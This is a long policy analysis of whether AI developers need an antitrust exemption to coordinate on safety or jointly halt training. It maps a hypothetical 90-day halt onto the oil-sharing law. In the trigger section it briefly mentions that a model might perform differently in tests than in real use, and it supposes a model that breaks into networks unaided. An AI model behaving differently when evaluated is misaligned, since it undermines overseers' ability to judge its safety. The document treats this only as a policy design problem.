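Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, gave the first public sign of how the Trump administration saw the request. At Georgetown University on 15 September, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells". The combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", he said, according to the Mondaq article. In his view, regulation would protect the leading companies from new competitors, and an exemption would let them stop competing with one another.

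Ferguson described this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* makes clear that the exemptions he doubted would let companies agree on limits to AI development. He does not oppose legal certainty for companies in general. In 2024 he voted against withdrawing the agencies' guidelines on collaboration, and he later complained that the withdrawal had left businesses "in the dark".

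Two antitrust officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective AI products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division, said that companies could make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

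Smaller developers fear how the leading companies would use the protection. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind a waiver. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a July newsletter article from AI Central, explains that even in a sincere safety program, a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors' models can go on sale.

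Other critics question the leaders' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks instead. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reported that Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, complained in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers. Sacks was objecting to regulation, and Amodei had not yet requested a waiver.

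### Positions in between

OpenAI has been less interested than Anthropic in an exemption. Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety. Evan Miller, the antitrust lawyer who described four paths to safety coordination, also thinks companies have more room to work together than the debate suggests. He points to existing procedures that offer varying protection and oversight.

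Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official who offered to meet with AI laboratories that had concerns, took a similar view and mentioned the 2014 statement on cybersecurity as a possible model. A meeting would let a company learn the department's view of its plan before spending months on a formal request, but Woodward's successor might disagree with him. In July, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the Antitrust Division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

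The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published unnamed antitrust experts' views on whether agreements to slow the release of AI need special protection in *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026). Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. At least one would accept an exemption. The Chamber chose the experts and published only some of what they wrote, so their answers indicate which arguments specialists commonly make, but not how many specialists hold each view.

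### Safety talks or limits on pace

Much of the disagreement disappears once the conduct is clear:

| Who | Conduct under discussion | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Certain safety conversations | The government should issue a narrow waiver |
| Lehane | Safety conversations | No waiver needed |
| Woodward | Coordination on safety concerns | Existing law is enough, and companies can ask for a meeting |
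| Kanter | Collaboration on safety and security | Already lawful |
| Companies that approached Congress and regulators | A joint slowdown | They want a broad exemption |
| Ferguson | Agreed limits on development | Deeply suspicious |
| Schiff and Banks | Both | Protect both, with prior notice of any slowdown |

Kanter's statement that antitrust law allows safety work does not settle whether a company may agree with its rivals to stop training, and neither does Lehane's. Meserole's evidence about distillation supports an exemption for sharing information but does little to justify one for a halt. The Schiff bill adds to the confusion by putting both kinds of conduct under the same heading, so a senator who wants engineers to share lists of suspicious accounts would also have to vote to allow private agreements on the pace of AI.

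### What they still disagree about

The remaining question about safety talks is whether the fear of private lawsuits justifies a new law. Just Security argues that guidance would help but would not be enough, and Felstead thinks legislation would be cleaner. Congress chose legislation for cybersecurity in 2015, twenty months after the agencies issued their statement. Opponents of a new exemption think courts can already recognize honest cooperation and that each exemption adds clutter to the law. Neither side has much evidence about how courts would treat AI safety talks, since no court has ruled on them.

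The main disagreement about limits on pace is over who should decide. Under the Schiff bill, the companies would decide when to stop and when to start again, and the government could step in afterward. Critics want elected officials to set the rules. Congress would have to pass an exemption too, so Amodei's concern that laws take time does not settle the disagreement. An exemption might still be quicker to write, since the Schiff bill is nine pages long and creates no regulator.

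Anthropic has lately put more effort into seeking government action. In the autumn it gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a dangerous model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the threat would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further, proposing that legislation include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

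If Congress limited the pace of AI development, developers could obey the limits without agreeing among themselves, and most of the case for an exemption would disappear. The draft bill alone would not have that effect. It would let a judge suspend a model that posed an imminent threat, but developers who wanted to stop before anyone could prove such a threat would still need their rivals to stop too.

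Ferguson's moat argument is also partly about government rules. A halt among the four largest developers would by itself help Cohere, which could keep training. It would hurt Cohere if a law then applied the leaders' chosen limits to everyone, or if the leaders saved money during the halt and kept their customers with existing models. Supporters could partly meet this objection by giving smaller companies and outside experts a say in the limits. Just Security notes that the bill would protect small developers as well as large ones, but the bill would not require large developers to include small ones.

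The last disagreement is about whether antitrust officials should weigh safety at all. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when a pause might get full rule-of-reason review. One of the Chamber's experts objected that officials would then have to balance harm to competition against benefits of a different kind. The expert said that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids this and that antitrust agencies have no expertise in judging such benefits. The expert also warned that once officials accepted AI safety as a justification, other industries would ask them to accept other social goals. An exemption passed by Congress would avoid that problem, because legislators would make the trade-off themselves.

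## How the oil design would apply to an AI training halt

Congress could adapt Section 252 to protect a short training halt. Officials would have much more control than under the Schiff bill, because the companies could not stop training together until the Attorney General had approved a written plan. Most of the oil procedure would need only small changes. The trigger and the data rules would need rewriting, because the oil trigger relies on a treaty and the oil data rules rely on figures that officials can safely add together.

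### Published proposals

Nobody seems to have published an AI bill modeled on Section 252, but several writers have proposed parts of one. Felstead came closest by proposing to allow safety pauses under the joint research law. In the 2025 version, he would have limited them to "specific, narrowly-defined safety triggers", but left open who would decide that a trigger had been met.

In June 2026 Felstead added that policymakers would have to build a narrow mechanism deliberately and might not have much time. He did not mention the oil law, but his point supports writing the rules before anyone needs them, as Congress did for oil.

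Unlike the later Schiff bill, the Law Reform Institute's May 2025 draft protected only exchanges of information and assistance. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, describes four versions of their scheme: voluntary pauses, a collective agreement, a shared auditor, and a legal duty to test models and pause. A government-approved agreement would fall between the shared auditor and the legal duty.

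Some of the demand is for a standby power. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signers of the July letter "don't want a pause" now, but want companies to have the option of pausing later with outside support.

The design that follows is hypothetical, and so are the companies in it.

### A 90-day halt, feature by feature

Suppose Congress passes such a law, and three American developers, Marlow, Pike and Sutter, use it to stop all training runs above a set size for 90 days.

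Congress would most likely give the Energy Department's role to the Commerce Department. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) coordinates government reviews of models that companies have agreed to share before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Congress could instead choose Homeland Security, which administers the section 708 process and has a role in the review framework that President Trump ordered in June, as VKTR (2026) reported. CAISI has more relevant experience, but its reviews are voluntary and it does not block releases. Commerce exists largely to promote American business, which is a good reason to keep requiring the Attorney General's approval.

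| Feature | Oil companies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Official request | Energy invites a company after Justice approves it | Commerce invites a developer after Justice approves it |
| Agency approval | Justice approves the agreement, and Energy and Justice approve plans, with FTC advice | Same, with Commerce in Energy's place |
| Written plan | Describes types of action | Defines the banned training, the exceptions and the conditions for restarting |
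| Trigger | President determines that the treaty requires oil sharing | President determines, on a published CAISI finding, that a model has passed a danger level set by law |
| Time limit | 90 days, renewable without limit | 90 days, renewable once, then only if Congress agrees |
| Attended meetings | A federal employee attends every meeting | Same, with a technical expert and an antitrust lawyer |
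| Data handling | Energy approves the types of data and normally combines the figures | Commerce inspects each company and tells the others only whether everyone has stopped |
| Burden of proof | Company proves it followed the rules, and the accuser proves a purpose of injuring competition | Same, with that purpose defined more closely |
| Revocation | Justice can revoke at any time, for future conduct only | Same |
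| Contract defense | Covers breaches caused mainly by emergency action | Same, for delayed models and the products that depend on them |

### Preparing the halt

Marlow could not choose its partners, because Commerce would invite each developer. The defense would cover drafting once the official process had begun, so the three companies could write a plan well before anyone had to decide that a halt was necessary. Being able to plan ahead is probably the most useful part of the oil design for AI developers. The pandemic agreement under section 708 took nearly five months to approve, longer than this halt would last.

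The agencies have divided the work this way before. When the Energy Department sponsored an agreement among nuclear fuel companies under section 708, the Justice Department led the monitoring with help from Energy and the FTC. But the Attorney General's approval may be a weaker check than it appears. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* found no reports of the Attorney General rejecting a section 708 agreement, probably because the agencies settle the terms together beforehand.

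Smaller developers would therefore need to raise any objections to the plan while the companies were drafting it. Under Section 252's default rule, they could attend the meetings and present their case. The exception that closes meetings of IEA bodies would not apply, because no international AI agency would be involved. Commerce would still need the power to close sessions where engineers explained how a model could attack a power grid.

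The plan would also have to be more exact than an oil plan. Suppose it bans training runs above 10^27 calculations for 90 days. Marlow's largest data center performs 10^20 calculations a second, so a run there would take about 116 days to reach the limit. Marlow could start a run on the first day of the halt, reach 78 percent of the limit by the last, and continue the next day, having obeyed the plan without delaying its training.

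To prevent this, the plan could ban work on any model that a company intends to train beyond the limit, or cap the computing power that each model may use during the halt. It would also have to specify whether companies could keep adjusting their existing models and running safety experiments. An oil plan can leave the choice of ships until later, but a training plan that left these points open might not stop any training.

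### The trigger

On 1 June CAISI reports that Pike's newest model can break into computer networks by itself. The President determines that the legal trigger has been met, and the Federal Register publishes the determination. The halt then runs until 29 August unless the President renews it.

The oil treaty's trigger is a 7 percent shortage. A danger level for AI could also be a number, such as a certain success rate at exploiting software flaws. Holland & Knight used a similar example to describe Amodei's checkpoints.

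That number would be difficult to measure. If the trigger were 10 percent and Pike's model succeeded in 12 of 100 attempts, its true rate could plausibly be between 7 and 20 percent. With 120 successes in 1,000 attempts, the plausible range would narrow to between 10 and 14 percent, which is much stronger evidence that the model had passed the trigger. The law would therefore have to set the number and difficulty of the tests as well as the trigger. Even then, a model might perform differently in a test than in real use.

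A trigger can also be too strict, as the oil-sharing trigger probably has been. If Congress required proof that a model had already caused great harm, the halt would come too late to prevent that harm.

### Keeping everyone stopped

The oil companies' duties under the Voluntary Agreement are loose. The Department of Energy's text asks them to "endeavor in good faith" to carry out plans, taking into account limits such as "economic or other detriment". A training halt would cause AI developers economic detriment every day, so they would need firmer duties.

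Expulsion would not work as a punishment either. An oil company that the government expels loses antitrust protection that it may want for future cooperation. If Commerce expelled Sutter for secretly training a model, Sutter would be free to continue training it. An AI law would need fines or a court order, which would make the agreement more like regulation than the oil agreement is.

The oil rules on leaving the agreement fit an AI halt better. If Pike gave the usual 30 days' notice on the first day of the halt, Commerce could add the 60-day emergency delay and hold Pike to the agreement for all 90 days.

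To check compliance, inspectors would need to know how many chips each company has, how much electricity it uses, which jobs it is running, and what its next model is for. Some of this information would stay sensitive longer than an oil company's inventory figures, which go out of date within weeks. A rival that learned how Sutter trains its models could use the method long afterward, and so could a foreign government that stole the files.

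The three AI companies would need to know much less about one another than oil companies do in an emergency, although the government would learn far more. If inspectors add up the computing power that all three are using for banned training and the total is zero, each company's share must also be zero. Commerce could publish that total every day. If it rose above zero, Marlow would know that Pike or Sutter had cheated, but not which one, and Commerce could investigate before naming anyone.

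Any joint safety work during the halt would carry more antitrust risk. Felstead noted that a company with access to a competitor's unreleased model might infer market-sensitive information from it. If Marlow's engineers tested Pike's new model in July, they would have a good idea of what Pike could sell in the autumn.

Amodei's embedded evaluators could do some of the inspecting. Holland & Knight reported that he compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. But under Section 252's meeting rule, Commerce could not leave all the monitoring to outside evaluators.

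### Ending the halt

For AI, a limit of one renewal would be safer than the oil law's unlimited renewals, because members might come to like the halt. For anything beyond 180 days, Congress could use the fast procedure that Section 252 provides for votes on certain oil plans. The U.S. Code lets senators move to take a resolution out of committee after 20 days and limits debate on it to 10 hours.

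If the Attorney General revoked the plan on day 40, the companies would lose the defense for any further joint restraint. Marlow could still decide on its own to stay stopped. AI developers would not need the 90 days that oil companies get to finish their work after an emergency, because they have no shipments under way and could resume training almost at once. They would need to decide separately when to do so. If they agreed on a restart date or pace that was not in the plan, they would probably have no defense.

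### The halt in court

To defeat Marlow's defense in a lawsuit over the halt, a subscriber would have to prove that the company's purpose was to injure competition.

That test would be harder to apply to an AI halt than to an oil case. An oil company can divert a cargo to Italy without wanting less competition in Texas. AI developers say openly that they want relief from competitive pressure to rush, which a plaintiff could describe as a wish to injure competition. The law should specify that stopping for the approved period is not enough to prove a bad purpose, but that trying to hold back a particular rival is.

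Developers might also have commercial motives for a halt. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, according to *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. A company preparing to list its shares might welcome a halt that cut its training costs while investors studied its accounts. That motive might disqualify the company from protection under the Schiff bill's exclusive-purpose test, but under the oil rule, a wish to save money would not be enough to defeat the defense.

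The contract defense would help Marlow if it had promised a bank its next model by 1 August and the halt was the main reason it missed that date. A software company that had promised its own customers a product based on that model could also use the defense, even if it had not joined the agreement. But Marlow could not use the defense to avoid paying for rented chips that it could still use for smaller jobs.

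Neither defense would protect Marlow's directors if shareholders sued them for agreeing to the halt, a risk Holland & Knight lists alongside trade secrets and export controls. European courts could still apply their own competition law.

### No treaty to carry out

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that no treaty covers an AI training halt. American oil companies that help the IEA are helping their government keep a treaty promise to other countries.

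Congress could write a trigger for AI without a treaty, since section 708 works without one, but that law could not make foreign governments stop their own developers. The President's decision to start a halt would also be easier to portray as a favor to the companies, because the United States would have no outside obligation to start one.

The signers of the July letter seem to want the international agreement that is missing for AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the letter as a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. If governments agreed on such a framework, Congress could tie the defense to it, as it did with oil. Until then, an American law could protect planning and perhaps a short halt, but it would be a poor basis for a long one.

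### Protecting a cut in output

The oil design mostly protects work that brings oil to market or moves it to where it is scarce. A training halt would reduce supply instead. The Voluntary Agreement's clause on joint production changes is a weak precedent, because any cuts under it would be a side effect of moving oil to countries that need it, whereas the AI developers' plan would mainly be to stop training.

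According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, has argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law on ancillary restraints already protects them. If he is right, a halt is more like an oil release than it appears. But no court has accepted that argument for AI, and a company would be taking a large risk by relying on it.

John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told the site that the developers had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. He thought they could have stressed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence.

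That advice would also improve the plan. An oil emergency ends when supply recovers, which officials can measure. If 90 days of halted training pass without a disaster, nobody can be sure the halt prevented one. The plan should list the safety work the companies will do during the halt, such as fixing the flaw in Pike's model, and let training resume as soon as independent tests show that the fix works. Without such a list, it would be hard to justify renewing the halt or to end it.

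### Developers who keep training

AI developers outside a halt could catch up with those inside it, a more lasting gain than the customers an oil company might win by refusing to share. If a foreign developer six months behind Marlow kept working, a 90-day halt might cut Marlow's lead to three months, and a renewal might erase it.

The loss would be smaller if the outsider depended on copying American models, because it would have fewer new ones to copy. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would pose a different problem because nobody could recall the copies already in circulation, and users could keep improving them throughout the halt.

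The US government could order American developers outside the agreement to stop training if Congress gave it that power, but it would need other governments' help to stop foreign ones. One safeguard would be to let the Commerce Department end the halt early if an outside developer came too close to catching up with those that had stopped.

### Members who benefit too much

Critics also worry that a halt would help its members too much. David Sacks has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and using the request for an exemption as a pretext to build a cartel, according to Clubic. The danger to smaller rivals would be greatest if the plan's conditions later applied to every developer. If each had to pass a $50 million test before training a large model, the test would cost 0.25 percent of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 25 percent for one with $200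 million.

Open drafting meetings and the government's power to choose the members would both help. Section 252 lets the antitrust agencies largely choose when to report to Congress, but an AI law should require a report within, say, 30 days of the end of each halt, while Congress could still act on the findings.

### Protection for the next emergency

An AI law written only for training halts could fail if governments chose a different measure. The oil defense failed this way in the Gulf crisis of 1990-91, when governments chose to release oil stocks instead of sharing oil, and the defense did not cover the release.

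Halting new training would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were already running. In a similar incident, Marlow, Pike and Sutter might need to agree to limit how many agents they run at once, withdraw a model from sale, or delay a release. If the law covered only training, they would have no antitrust defense for any of those agreements.

The Schiff bill avoids this gap by covering more than training, but it lets the companies act without approval. Cooperation can worry antitrust specialists even when it improves security. In ProMarket, Madhavi Singh warned that Project Glasswing, a group Anthropic formed to find and fix software flaws with its Mythos model, could become a front for a cartel if regulators don't oversee it.

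Section 252 protects drafting a plan more broadly than carrying one out, which offers a way to balance the two dangers. An AI law could let companies draft plans for any serious AI danger, with a federal monitor in the room, but forbid any joint restriction until a specific plan was approved. Companies could then prepare several responses before they knew which one they would need. Rivals might still reveal their schedules while drafting, so the meeting and data rules would have to apply from the start.

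This design could delay a joint halt. If a danger arose that no existing plan covered, the companies would need a new plan, with a 20-day wait unless Commerce and Justice shortened it. Until then, each company could halt training only on its own.
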